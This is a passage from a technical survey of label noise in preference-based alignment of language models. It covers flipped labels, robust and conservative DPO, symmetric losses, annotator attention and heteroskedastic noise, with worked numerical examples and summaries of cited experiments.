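Flips also weaken the policy's preference for the higher-reward response, and no single change in $\beta$ corrects this at every gap. In the earlier two-response example, with a true gap of 1 and $\beta=0.5$, a policy trained on accurate labels produces $y_1$ 83% of the time. A flip rate of 0.2 reduces the learned gap to 0.57 and the share of $y_1$ to 68%, the same as with accurate labels and $\beta=0.88$. At a true gap of 3, the same flip rate has the effect of raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1.23. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.20 would compensate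 at that gap, but a true gap of 0.5 would then affect the policy as much as a gap of 0.73 does with accurate labels and $\beta=0.5$.

### When the ranking survives

Since $q$ is above one half exactly when $\sigma(\Delta)$ is, flips never reverse the expected majority on a pair. But a reward model gives each response a single score, so the gaps between its scores must be additive, and the shrunken gaps are not. If three responses have rewards of 3, 0.5 and 0, a flip rate of 0.2 shrinks the gaps between neighbors from 2.5 and 0.5 to 1.12 and 0.30. These sum to 1.42, but votes between the first and third responses imply a gap of 1.22. No set of scores can match all three gaps, so the fitted scores depend on which pairs the dataset contains.

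Random label flips don't change the learned ranking if the model can give every response its own score and the dataset compares every pair equally often. Under these conditions, the fitted scores rank responses by their overall win rates. Flipping each label with probability $\epsilon < 1/2$ changes a win rate $w$ to $\epsilon+(1-2\epsilon)w$, which preserves the order.

Random flips in annotators' choices can reverse the ranking of two responses when the training comparisons are unbalanced. Suppose accuracy adds 3 to a response's reward, three style features add 0.9 each, and every training pair differs in just one of these four features. An accurate but plain response has a true reward of 3, and an inaccurate response with all three style features has 2.7. If 20% of choices are flipped, a linear reward model learns 1.22 for accuracy and 0.52 for each style feature, so the stylish response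 now scores higher, at 1.55. The flips were independent of style and accuracy, but they shrank the one large advantage proportionally more than the three small ones.

A linear model avoids such reversals under a symmetry condition that Paul Ruud studied for discrete choice in the 1980s and that Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan extended to general regressions. Let $x$ be the difference between two responses' features and $\theta^\top x$ the true reward gap. Among pairs with the same true gap, the average of any other weighted sum $b^\top x$ must be proportional to that gap. This condition holds if $x$ has mean zero and follows a Gaussian or any other distribution with elliptical contours.

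The proof uses Jensen's inequality. The recorded vote depends on $x$ only through the true gap, and the logistic loss is convex, so replacing $b^\top x$ with its average given the true gap cannot increase the expected loss. By the condition, that average is $c\,\theta^\top x$ for some constant $c$, so some multiple of the true weights does at least as well as any other weights. Under this condition, flips therefore change the scale of the learned reward but not the relative weights of its features. The example above violates the condition because its pairs differ in one feature at a time, and yes-or-no features generally violate it to some degree.

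Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that if a learned reward orders all responses correctly, the policy optimal for it earns a higher true reward than the reference policy. Such a policy raises the probability of better responses relative to worse ones, whatever the sizes of the gaps between their learned rewards. The result doesn't show how much of the possible improvement the policy achieves.

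### Putting the flips into the likelihood

Economists know this problem from surveys that record yes-or-no answers wrongly. *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting* (Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton, 1998) solves it by including the errors in the model. For preferences, this means fitting the rewards that make the recorded votes most probable under $\epsilon+(1-2\epsilon)\sigma(\Delta)$ instead of $\sigma(\Delta)$. At $\epsilon=0.2$, a 77.2% majority then implies $\sigma(\Delta)=0.953$, which gives the true gap of 3.

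Their general version has separate error rates for the two outcomes and works if the rates sum to less than one. It can also estimate the rates along with the other parameters, because flips make the recorded majorities on the most lopsided pairs level off at $1-\epsilon$ instead of approaching 100%. This requires a model that predicts which pairs should be lopsided. If each pair had its own unrestricted gap, any flip rate below the smallest minority share would fit the votes equally well.

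Hausman reports that, when applied to US survey data on job changes, the method estimated that the survey had recorded 6% of people who stayed in their jobs as changers and 31% of changers as stayers. Allowing for these errors changed many of the coefficients substantially. Hausman and coauthors also tried maximum rank correlation, which picks the coefficients whose predicted ranking best matches the recorded outcomes. It doesn't require knowing the error rates or the exact shape of the choice curve. Most coefficients were close to those from the corrected likelihood, and a follow-up step estimated the error rates at 4% and 40%. In reward modeling, this kind of method could recover the relative weights of features but not the overall scale of the rewards.

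The same likelihood has since reappeared in alignment research. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, start from the formula for the shrunken gap, solve it for the true gap and substitute the result into the usual loss. They arrive at

$$L(\Delta)=-\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1},\qquad a=\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $\Delta$ is the model's gap in favor of the response recorded as chosen. A line of algebra shows that $\epsilon+(1-2\epsilon)\sigma(\Delta)$ equals $(1-\epsilon)(e^{\Delta}+a)/(e^{\Delta}+1)$. The new loss therefore differs from the 1998 likelihood, with equal error rates, only by a constant, and both have the same minimum. Wang and colleagues use it to train reward models and, with the DPO expression for the gap, to train policies directly. They call the policy version UDPO.

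No correction can restore the information that flips destroy. By the usual formula for the information in a yes-or-no outcome, measuring a gap near zero to a given precision takes $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many votes as it would without flips, or 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2. At the same flip rate, measuring a gap of 3 takes about 11 times as many, because recorded majorities near the cap barely change with the true gap.

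### Robust DPO

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) corrects the loss instead of the model, adapting a method from classification with noisy labels. The aim is a loss that, averaged over the random label flips, equals the DPO loss on the true labels.

Write $L(w,l)$ for the DPO loss when $w$ is the chosen response and $l$ the other, and $\hat L$ for the loss they seek. If the true choice is $w$, the record shows $w$ with probability $1-\epsilon$ and $l$ with probability $\epsilon$. If the true choice is $l$, the probabilities are reversed. The new loss therefore has to satisfy two equations:

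$$(1-\epsilon)\hat L(w,l)+\epsilon\hat L(l,w)=L(w,l),$$
$$\epsilon\hat L(w,l)+(1-\epsilon)\hat L(l,w)=L(l,w).$$

Multiply the first by $1-\epsilon$ and the second by $\epsilon$, then subtract. The terms in $\hat L(l,w)$ cancel, and the coefficient of $\hat L(w,l)$ is $(1-\epsilon)^2-\epsilon^2=1-2\epsilon$. Dividing by it gives

$$\hat L(w,l)=\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(w,l)-\epsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

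At a flip rate of 0.2, the correction counts each recorded vote as 1.33 votes for the recorded choice and −0.33 votes for the other. If 77.2% of the recorded votes favor $y_1$, its corrected share is $1.33\times0.772-0.33\times0.228$, or 95.3%, which is the share it would have without flips.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned policy's parameters is at most of the order of $\frac{1}{1-2\epsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\epsilon$ is the flip rate, $d$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of comparisons. Reaching the same error as with unflipped labels therefore takes about $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as much data, or 25 times as much at a flip rate of 0.4. The result assumes that the flip rate is known, that the policies' log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from normalization, and that the comparisons cover those features well. For neural networks,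 the bound has an additional term that more data does not remove.

The negative votes cause a problem when each pair has only one vote. The corrected share of the recorded choice is then 133%, which no finite gap can match. The loss on that pair falls without limit as the model's gap grows, so a flexible model can keep lowering its training loss by widening the gap in favor of every recorded choice, including the flipped ones. Bounding the parameters, as in the proof, or stopping training early prevents this.

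### Label smoothing

A simpler and older remedy is label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. Its loss is

$$(1-\epsilon)\,L(w,l)+\epsilon\,L(l,w).$$

Label smoothing differs from robust DPO by a sign and the missing division, and the sign reverses the direction of the correction. It gives each recorded choice 0.8 of a vote and the other response 0.2, which has the same average effect as flipping the labels a second time. When the true gap is 3, a recorded majority of 77.2% becomes 66.3%, and the learned gap falls from 1.22 to 0.68. Two rounds of flips at a rate of 0.2 have the same effect as one round at a rate of 0.32.

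Label smoothing helps against overfitting. When a pair has a single vote, ordinary DPO pushes the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards toward infinity. The smoothed loss is minimized at a gap of $\log((1-\epsilon)/\epsilon)$, which limits the harm from memorizing a wrong label.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the misclassification loss. They criticize both losses as biased because neither averages to the clean DPO loss. This objection matters little for the misclassification loss because, unlike the smoothed loss, it has its minimum at the true gap when the flip rate is right and there is enough data, even though its value there differs from that of the clean loss.

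### Symmetric losses

Another approach avoids having to know the flip rate. Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses, for which $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ is a constant $K$. An example is the sigmoid loss $\ell(z)=\sigma(-z)$. Averaging over flips gives

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z)+\epsilon\,\ell(-z)=(1-2\epsilon)\,\ell(z)+\epsilon K.$$

Uniform flips only rescale the loss and add a constant, so whatever minimizes it on clean labels also minimizes it on noisy ones.

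Symmetric losses such as the sigmoid loss can recover which response is better, but the reward gaps they produce don't reflect how strongly people preferred it. Whether 55%, 73% or 95% of annotators choose $y_1$, the sigmoid loss keeps falling as the gap between $y_1$ and the other response grows, so training has to stop for some other reason. When annotators are closely divided, a policy trained this way may move further from the reference policy than their preferences justify.

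Nishimori and colleagues also consider one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who tends to pick the first response. Swapping the two responses reverses both the label and the sign of the gap, so the loss stays the same. If the order of the responses is random, one-sided errors therefore act on average like flips at a single rate. This argument does not apply in general to another bias they mention, in which annotators favor GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. If the favored system has a recognizable style, the errors correlate with a feature that the reward model can learn.

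### How strongly a single vote pulls

These losses differ most in how they respond to votes that contradict what the model has learned so far. The table gives the weight of one recorded vote in the gradient when the flip rate is 0.2 and the model's gap is 4, either for or against the recorded choice. The first four rows follow from formulas in Ray Chowdhury and colleagues and in Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), *When Human Preferences Flip*. The last row is the derivative of the sigmoid loss.

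| Loss | Model agrees with the vote | Model disagrees with the vote |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Label smoothing | −0.18 | 0.78 |
| Robust DPO | 0.35 | 1.32 |
| Misclassification likelihood | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If the model is right about the pair, a contradicting vote has a 93% chance of being a flip, so the misclassification likelihood gives it almost no weight. Robust DPO gives it more weight than ordinary DPO does and relies on the many correct votes elsewhere to cancel the resulting error. That works on average over a large dataset, but less well when a flexible model can memorize individual pairs. If the model is confidently wrong about a pair, however, the misclassification likelihood also gives almost no weight to the votes that would correct it.

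### Experiments with added flips

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on movie reviews. A GPT-2 model continued the opening words of IMDb reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs of continuations whose scores differed by more than 0.1, flipped 40% of the labels and trained on 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, label smoothing 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, which matched DPO on clean labels. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the standard loss reached 0.78, the smoothed loss 0.87 and the robust loss 0.94. Label smoothing helped in this second test even though it shrinks gaps further. The setting favored robust DPO because the flips were uniform and their rate was known.

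In a wider comparison, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B on a dialogue dataset and a summarization dataset, using the original labels and versions with 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-5 then compared each trained model's responses with those of its starting model. Averaged over the six conditions, the Llama model won 71.4% of comparisons after DPO, 70.7% after label smoothing, 84.7% after robust DPO and 85.9% after UDPO. For the Qwen model, the figures were 65.9%, 63.6%, 74.5% and 79.4%. On dialogue with 40% added flips, the Llama model's win rate was 69.8% after DPO and 85.6% after UDPO.

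Not all of this advantage comes from correcting flips. On the summarization data with no added flips, UDPO had a win rate of 86.3% with the Llama model, against 72.2% for DPO. But IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss and doesn't account for flips, reached 86.5%. DPO seems to have overfitted in this setup, and several changes to the loss would have helped. With 40% added flips on the same data and model, UDPO's win rate was 77.2%, below the 82.9% of Dr. DPO, which guards against unreliable pairs without modeling flips explicitly.

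### Guessing the flip rate wrongly

Most of these corrections need a value for $\epsilon$, which developers either estimate from repeated judgments or tune. Given a recorded share $q$ and a guess $\hat\epsilon$, both the misclassification likelihood and robust DPO aim for a corrected share of

$$\frac{q-\hat\epsilon}{1-2\hat\epsilon}.$$

Suppose the true gap is 1 and the true flip rate is 0.1, so that $q$ is 68.5%. Guessing a flip rate of 0.05 gives an estimated gap of 0.87, which is closer to the true gap than the uncorrected 0.78. A guess of 0.2 gives 1.44, and a guess of 0.3 gives 3.23. Above 0.315, flips would account for the entire minority, and the estimated gap goes to infinity. In this example, guessing 0.1 too high produces about twice as much error as making no correction.

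Wang and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion, proving that their loss still finds the right solution when the guessed flip rate is too high. They recommend setting it high enough to cover whatever noise there may be. Their proof assumes that true preferences are certain, so that without flips everyone would choose the same response. The true gap between the responses is then infinite, and a correction cannot overshoot it. In a simulation with a single pair and 20% flips, ordinary training settled at a preference probability of 80%, while their loss pushed it toward 100% whether they set the flip rate to 0.2 or 0.4. Pushing it toward 100% would be a mistake for a pair where 73% of careful annotators prefer $y_1$ and 27% prefer $y_2$.

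Treating minority choices as errors may be reasonable for questions with a right answer. When those choices reflect close calls or different tastes, overestimating the error rate erases them, and the policy moves too far from the reference policy, as if $\beta$ had been lowered.

A flip rate tuned for performance does not measure how noisy the labels are. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that 0.1 worked best. The error detector that Pan and colleagues used flagged 39% of the labels in the same dataset, although many of those labels probably compare responses of similar quality. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues judged the settings by how often the policy ranked held-out pairs in the recorded order. This score is a poor measure of how far apart the policy places the two responses in a pair, since doubling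 every gap would leave it unchanged.

### Flip rates that depend on the example

The misclassification likelihood can easily give each comparison its own flip rate $\epsilon$. Xu and colleagues predict this rate with a logistic regression on the two responses' lengths, their log-probabilities under the model and the policy's implied rewards. They first train the policy briefly, then alternate between updating the flip model and the policy. If the predicted rate for a pair exceeds one half, the gradient reverses and the policy learns the opposite of the recorded choice.

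Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, give each annotator a reliability $\eta$, the probability that the annotator's label matches the collective preference. Training alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability that each label is correct,

$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)},$$

where $p$ is the model's current probability for the recorded choice. If the annotator's reliability is 0.8 and the model gives the recorded choice a probability of only 0.1, $w$ is 0.31. The second step trains the policy with 0.31 of a vote for the recorded choice and 0.69 for the other, and resets each annotator's reliability to the average $w$ of their labels. Adding this procedure to four existing alignment methods raised win rates on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7 points.

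Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates of annotators' reliability converge to the true values if the model's preference probabilities are already correct and not all equal to one half. In practice, the model learns those probabilities from the same labels. If it has learned a common mistake, it will rate the annotators who make that mistake as reliable and give less weight to the others.

More flexible flip models also make it harder to tell errors from weak preferences. A 60% majority fits either a reward gap of 0.41 with no flips or a very large gap with a flip rate of nearly 40%. If the whole dataset shares one flip rate, the pairs with lopsided majorities distinguish these explanations by limiting how high that rate can be. If each pair can have its own rate, the estimated split between errors and weak preferences depends on which features the flip model and the reward model may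 use, unless annotators judge some of the pairs again.

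## Noise that is larger for some comparisons than for others

Suppose some training pairs differ only in accuracy and others only in style. Being accurate adds 2 to a response's true reward, and being stylish adds 1.5. Annotators see style at a glance, so they judge it without extra noise, and the fitted style gap is 1.5. Accuracy takes work to check, so hurried annotators perceive the accuracy gap with extra noise of variance 8. The earlier formula for misjudged gaps divides this gap by $\sqrt{1+\pi}$, about 2.04, so the fitted accuracy gap is 0.98.

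Equal noise would have shrunk both gaps by about the same factor. Unequal noise changes the trade-off between them. An accurate but plain response deserves 0.5 more than a stylish but inaccurate one, yet the learned reward puts it 0.52 behind. If the reference policy produces the two equally often and $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy for the true rewards picks the accurate response 73% of the time. For the learned rewards, it does so 26% of the time. The policy favors what annotators can judge easily. (Noise in the reward model's own scores pulls the other way, toward noisily scored responses, because optimization seeks out scores that are too high by luck.)

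There are signs of this in real data. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared annotators' overall scores with the specific errors they marked and found that the scores under-represented factual errors and inconsistencies. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* describes learned rewards that give too much weight to length and agreement with the user and too little to factual correctness, and attributes this largely to unreliable annotation. Noise levels certainly vary, since labelers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) agreed with the researchers on about 65% to 85% of pairs, depending on the labeler and the difficulty of the comparison.

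### Close calls and hidden differences

Xing, whose example of responses A, B and C appeared at the start, models limited attention directly. The log odds of choosing one response over another are

$$\ell=\eta+\alpha\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the reward gap that an annotator would see after careful thought, $\alpha\geq 0$ is attention, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the first response. The Bradley–Terry model is the case with $\alpha=1$ and $\eta=0$. The economic theory of rational inattention motivates the formula. In this theory, gathering information takes effort, and people stop when learning more isn't worth the effort. If a unit of information takes effort $\kappa$, attention is $1/\kappa$, so differences that are hard to check get little attention. In the accuracy example, attention is about 0.49.

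A nearly even split among annotators can come from a small true gap between the responses or from a large gap that is hard to see. A gap of 0.2 with full attention gives log odds of 0.2, and so does a gap of 2 with attention of 0.1. In both cases, 55% of annotators choose the better response. Xing calls the first kind of pair "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". Errors on close pairs do little harm, because the responses are about equally good. On hidden pairs, the reward model learns only a fraction of a difference that may matter a great deal, such as a long-run risk in a plan that looks helpful.

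Hidden pairs also need more votes. When the log odds are small, halving attention quadruples the number of votes needed to tell which response is better. At zero attention, the votes are coin flips, and no number of them is enough. This is a problem for developers who send evenly split pairs back for more votes. Such pairs are the most informative under the Bradley–Terry model, but there may be some where nobody sees the difference.

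### The cycle test

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds around any cycle of comparisons sum to zero. For the cycle from A to B to C and back to A, the sum is $(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0$. Xing proves the converse: if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared responses, some set of rewards reproduces all the choice probabilities exactly. The sum stays zero when attention is equal across comparisons, since every term is multiplied by the same number, but generally not when attention is unequal.

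In the three-response example, attention is 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C, and 2 for B against C. Multiplying by the true gaps of 1, 2 and 1 gives log odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0, which match the majorities given earlier. The sum around the cycle is nonzero, $0.4+2.0-0.4=2.0$, so no rewards fit all three log odds.

A Bradley–Terry fit still returns an answer. Xing shows that when log odds are small, this answer is close to a least-squares fit. With $r_C=0$ and equal numbers of each pair, it minimizes

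$$(r_A-r_B-0.4)^2+(r_A-0.4)^2+(r_B-2)^2.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $2r_A-r_B=0.8$ and $2r_B-r_A=1.6$, so $r_A=1.07$ and $r_B=1.33$, the same ranking as in the exact fit. This fit spreads the discrepancy of 2.0 evenly over the three pairs, moving each log odds by 0.67. The log odds of A over B were only 0.4 before the fit, so the shift puts B first.

The ranking also depends on how many comparisons of each pair the developer collects. If the developer collected 1.5 times as many comparisons of A with B as of each of the other pairs, the exact fit would rank A first.

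Xing ran the test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs reduced the data from 57,477 votes on 64 models to 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The part of the log odds that no set of rewards can represent made up 4.2% of their weighted sum of squares. Chance alone produces some of this, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. The share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of them.

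This is good evidence against a single score per chatbot, but weaker evidence for limited attention. Pooling votes across prompts and annotators can create cycles even when annotators pay full attention. The excess was largest on coding prompts, as expected if attention is limited, but it was not statistically significant there (p = 0.088). It was absent on mathematical prompts. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the overall result to p = 0.06. The misfit was also small, at roughly 0.001 bits per comparison after allowing for sampling noise.

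Passing the test doesn't show that the rewards are right. If annotators give every concise answer the same bonus, Bradley–Terry rewards fit their choices perfectly and the bonus becomes part of the reward. The accuracy and style comparisons above pass as well, because they form no cycle. Training sets rarely contain cycles. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) searched two public datasets and found one cycle among the 22,756 prompts of HelpSteer3 and none among the 6,765 of HelpSteer2.

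### Why choices alone cannot reveal the noise

Let $s$ be the scale of the noise in a comparison, so that annotators choose the better response with probability $\sigma(\Delta/s)$. Doubling both $\Delta$ and $s$ has no observable effect. If each pair can have its own scale, any rewards that agree with the majorities fit the votes. In Xing's example, rewards of 10, 1 and 0 with attention of 0.044, 0.04 and 2 fit exactly as well as rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If defaults can vary freely too, any rewards fit, including ones that put C first. Xing points out that a larger reward model or more votes cannot determine which rewards are correct, and a prior over rewards does so only by assumption.

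Economists who study discrete choices call $s$ the scale parameter. Standard software fixes it at one, so each estimated coefficient is a taste divided by a noise scale. When the noise variance differs between observations, the noise is called heteroskedastic. In a linear regression, this makes the standard errors wrong but leaves the coefficients unbiased. Adonis Yatchew and Zvi Griliches showed in the 1980s that it causes a more serious problem in binary choice models. Sarrias (2023) explains in *Estimating Heteroskedastic and Instrumental Variable Models for Binary Outcome Variables in R* that the standard estimators become inconsistent, which means that they settle on wrong values however much data there is.

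In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere worked out how to compare two groups of people under these conditions. If the groups have the same tastes and differ only in noise, one group's coefficients should all be the same multiple of the other's. A developer could apply this check to two reward models, one trained on labels from careful annotators and the other on labels from hurried ones. In the accuracy example, careful annotators would give weights of 2 and 1.5, and hurried ones 0.98 and 1.5. The first weight falls by about half and the second doesn't change, so hurrying did more than add the same noise to every comparison. The check can't show whether the hurried annotators missed the inaccuracies or didn't mind them.

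Economists still disagree about how much of the variation between people is taste and how much is noise. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes the view that much of it is a difference in scale, meaning that some consumers choose more randomly than others. The paper compares models of both kinds of variation on ten datasets.

### Corrections built for uniform noise

Correcting for a uniform flip rate can worsen the distortion from unequal noise. In the accuracy example, 72.8% of votes favor the accurate response and 81.8% favor the stylish one. A developer who assumes that 10% of all votes are flips would correct these shares to 78.5% and 89.7%. The fitted gaps become 1.29 for accuracy and 2.16 for style, so style's lead grows from 0.52 to 0.87.

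*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested a more elaborate method, RIME, on simulated robots. RIME was designed for uniform noise. It keeps labels that agree with its current reward model and reverses labels that strongly contradict it. On a running task with 30% of labels flipped at random, robots trained with RIME had an average return of 473. When the flipped labels were instead on the pairs that the reward model could least easily separate, the average was 182. With 40% flipped, the averages were 309 for random flips and 2 for flips on the hardest pairs. RIME has difficulty detecting errors on these pairs because a wrong label doesn't strongly contradict a reward model that scores both options about equally.

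Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that do not remove noise. RIME failed to rank first in 94% of settings on the running task, and in 63% and 56% on two walking tasks.

Structured noise isn't always harder to handle than random noise, however. On one of the walking tasks, label flips at the 40% level did less damage when they affected pairs of similar movements than when they were random (360 against 120). A small vision-language model that judged images of a pole-balancing task was wrong 45.8% of the time, yet the policy trained on its labels did far better than one trained with random flips at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, which in Xing's terms were hard because they were close, so the mistakes did little harm.

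### A noise scale for each prompt

Since choices reveal only $\Delta/s$, separating the two takes another measurement or an assumption. Khorasani and colleagues use annotators' ratings of how much better the chosen response is, on a scale from 1 to 3. Each rating sets a margin $m$ that the policy's implied reward gap $\Delta$ should exceed. The scale $s$ depends on the prompt, so that an unclear request can have noisier comparisons than a clear one. The loss for one comparison in their main version is

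$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta-m}{s}\right).$$

Their theorem says when the margins determine the scale. Suppose a prompt has three responses and we somehow know $(\Delta-m)/s$ for each pair. Add the values for A over B and B over C, then subtract the value for A over C. The rewards cancel, leaving

$$-\frac{m_{AB}+m_{BC}-m_{AC}}{s}.$$

If all three margins are 1, this equals $-1/s$, so a result of −0.5 means $s=2$. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, the result is zero whatever the scale is. In general, the scale is identifiable exactly when the margins can't be written as differences between fixed numbers assigned to the responses.

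The theorem offers little help in practice because annotators' labels don't reveal $(\Delta-m)/s$, and only 12 prompts in HelpSteer3 and none in HelpSteer2 have comparisons of different responses that meet the condition. Khorasani and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict the scale from features of the prompt. They first train five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, then fit the network to how far each policy's reward gaps fall short of the margins on the prompts it wasn't trained on.

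A large fitted scale may mean that annotators were noisy, or just that the auxiliary policies did badly on that kind of prompt. Khorasani and colleagues prove that more variable response lengths can raise the scale even if nothing else differs. Their best version removes this effect by dividing each response's log-probability ratio by its length.

With Llama-3.1-8B, this version beat ordinary DPO on 65.3% of 800 test prompts, compared with 56.6% when the scale was fixed at one. Without length normalization, the learned scale raised the win rate only slightly, from 54.8% with margins alone to 55.8%. Another reward model judged these tests, and if it also gives too little weight to qualities that annotators tend to miss, the win rates can't show whether the learned scale restored those qualities. The method also can't correct a trade-off between accuracy and style within a single prompt, because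 all comparisons for that prompt share one scale.

### Scales that vary between annotators

Some people notice differences much more reliably than others. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 participants judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their attention, measured as the increase in log odds per step of true difference, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. If half the annotators in a pool had the lowest value and half the highest, the pooled log odds would be 1.23 for a true gap of 1 but only 2.16 for a gap of 3. Mixing careful and careless people shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones, much as flipped labels do.

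Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the reward gap by a factor that depends on the annotator's characteristics, such as age. The factor can be negative for annotators who tend to pick the worse response. They learn this factor together with a single reward shared by everyone. Doubling the factor and halving the reward would leave their product unchanged, so they assume that part of the formula for the factor is known in advance and isn't zero. They alternate between fitting the reward and fitting the factor, and their proof that this converges requires a starting point close to the truth. This approach can correct for some annotators being more careful than others, but not for errors that all of them overlook.

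Many datasets include no information about annotators. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, treat sensitivity as a random draw instead, which economists call a random-coefficient or mixed logit model. Where DPO has a fixed $\beta$, MixDPO averages over a distribution of values $b$:

$$-\log\,\mathbb{E}_{b}\big[\sigma(b\,d)\big],$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios. Training fits the distribution, either lognormal or gamma, along with the policy. The lognormal version estimates the average from 16 random draws. (Imai and colleagues call the resulting gradients unbiased, but taking the logarithm of a noisy average creates a Jensen gap, though probably a small one here.)

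On PRISM, a dataset with diverse annotators, a Pythia-2.8B model trained with DPO beat its starting model in 51.1% of comparisons. MixDPO raised this to 59.6% with the lognormal distribution and 62.3% with the gamma. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the gamma version scored 58.2%, below DPO's 69.3%, while the lognormal version scored slightly above DPO. When Khorasani and colleagues used the lognormal version as a baseline, it won between 48% and 50% of comparisons with DPO.

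MixDPO also does not solve the accuracy problem. It uses the same distribution of sensitivity for every comparison, so two pairs with the same vote share get the same fitted gap, whether the responses are close in quality or the difference between them is hard to see. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly people respond to a shared notion of quality, not disagreement over what quality is.

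### Less weight on suspect choices

Dropping noisy comparisons may remove the only evidence about a quality that is hard to judge. Without the accuracy pairs, the reward model would learn nothing about accuracy. Multiplying their loss by a smaller weight wouldn't correct the fitted gap, which would still be 0.98 because 72.8% of the votes would still favor the accurate response. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that low-confidence labels were less useful than others but still better to include than to omit.

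*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) adjusts individual votes instead. A language model estimates how likely the chosen response is to reflect a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on a first impression. The reward gap for that vote is then multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the estimate rises. A vote for the unbiased answer to the same question keeps a factor near one.

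They tested this on questions with known answers, simulating annotators who picked the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with the adjustment gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any training and about 1.7% after training with the same factor for every vote. Using the same factor for every vote rescales the learned reward but doesn't change which answer it favors. When the reward gap is near zero, each vote shifts the learned reward in proportion to its factor, so one correct vote outweighs three biased ones only if its factor is more than three times as large as theirs.

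The language model in effect overrules the majority, so the result is limited by how well the model can spot the bias. For biases where it identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points. For the four biases where it did little better than chance, accuracy improved by at most one point. Real annotators' mistakes may also be harder to recognize than biases from textbook examples.

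### Making hidden differences easier to see

The most direct remedy is to help annotators notice what they are missing, perhaps with more time or better tools. In the accuracy example, reducing the extra noise variance from 8 to 1 would raise the fitted gap from 0.98 to 1.69, and accuracy would again count for more than style. Another option is debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate gives a weaker judge better reward labels than seeing the answer alone. All of these remedies depend on the judge being able to tell a real flaw from a persuasive but false accusation.

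When annotators can't see everything that matters, a developer can try to model what they believed. Lang and Forré (2025) develop the theory of this approach in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. If an annotator approved code that they wrongly thought an AI system had tested, the approval gives some evidence about the value of tested code but little about the code the system delivered. This inference depends on an accurate model of the annotator's beliefs.

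Response times might help to distinguish pairs that are close in quality from pairs whose difference annotators fail to notice. In the experiment with the bars, a choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Annotation platforms usually record these times. But judging text differs from judging angles, and someone who misses a factual error may answer just as quickly as someone who sees an obvious difference.

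A more dependable check is to have careful annotators rejudge a random sample of the accuracy pairs. If they choose the accurate response 88% of the time, their choices imply a reward gap of 2.0 instead of the original 0.98, so the reward for accuracy should be about twice as large. This check needs a separate sample for each quality that annotators might overlook, and someone has to suspect that they are overlooking it.

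## Noisy scores and ratings used to fit a reward

Preference datasets often contain scores as well as choices. For the data described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better of two responses and marked it as slightly better, better or much better.

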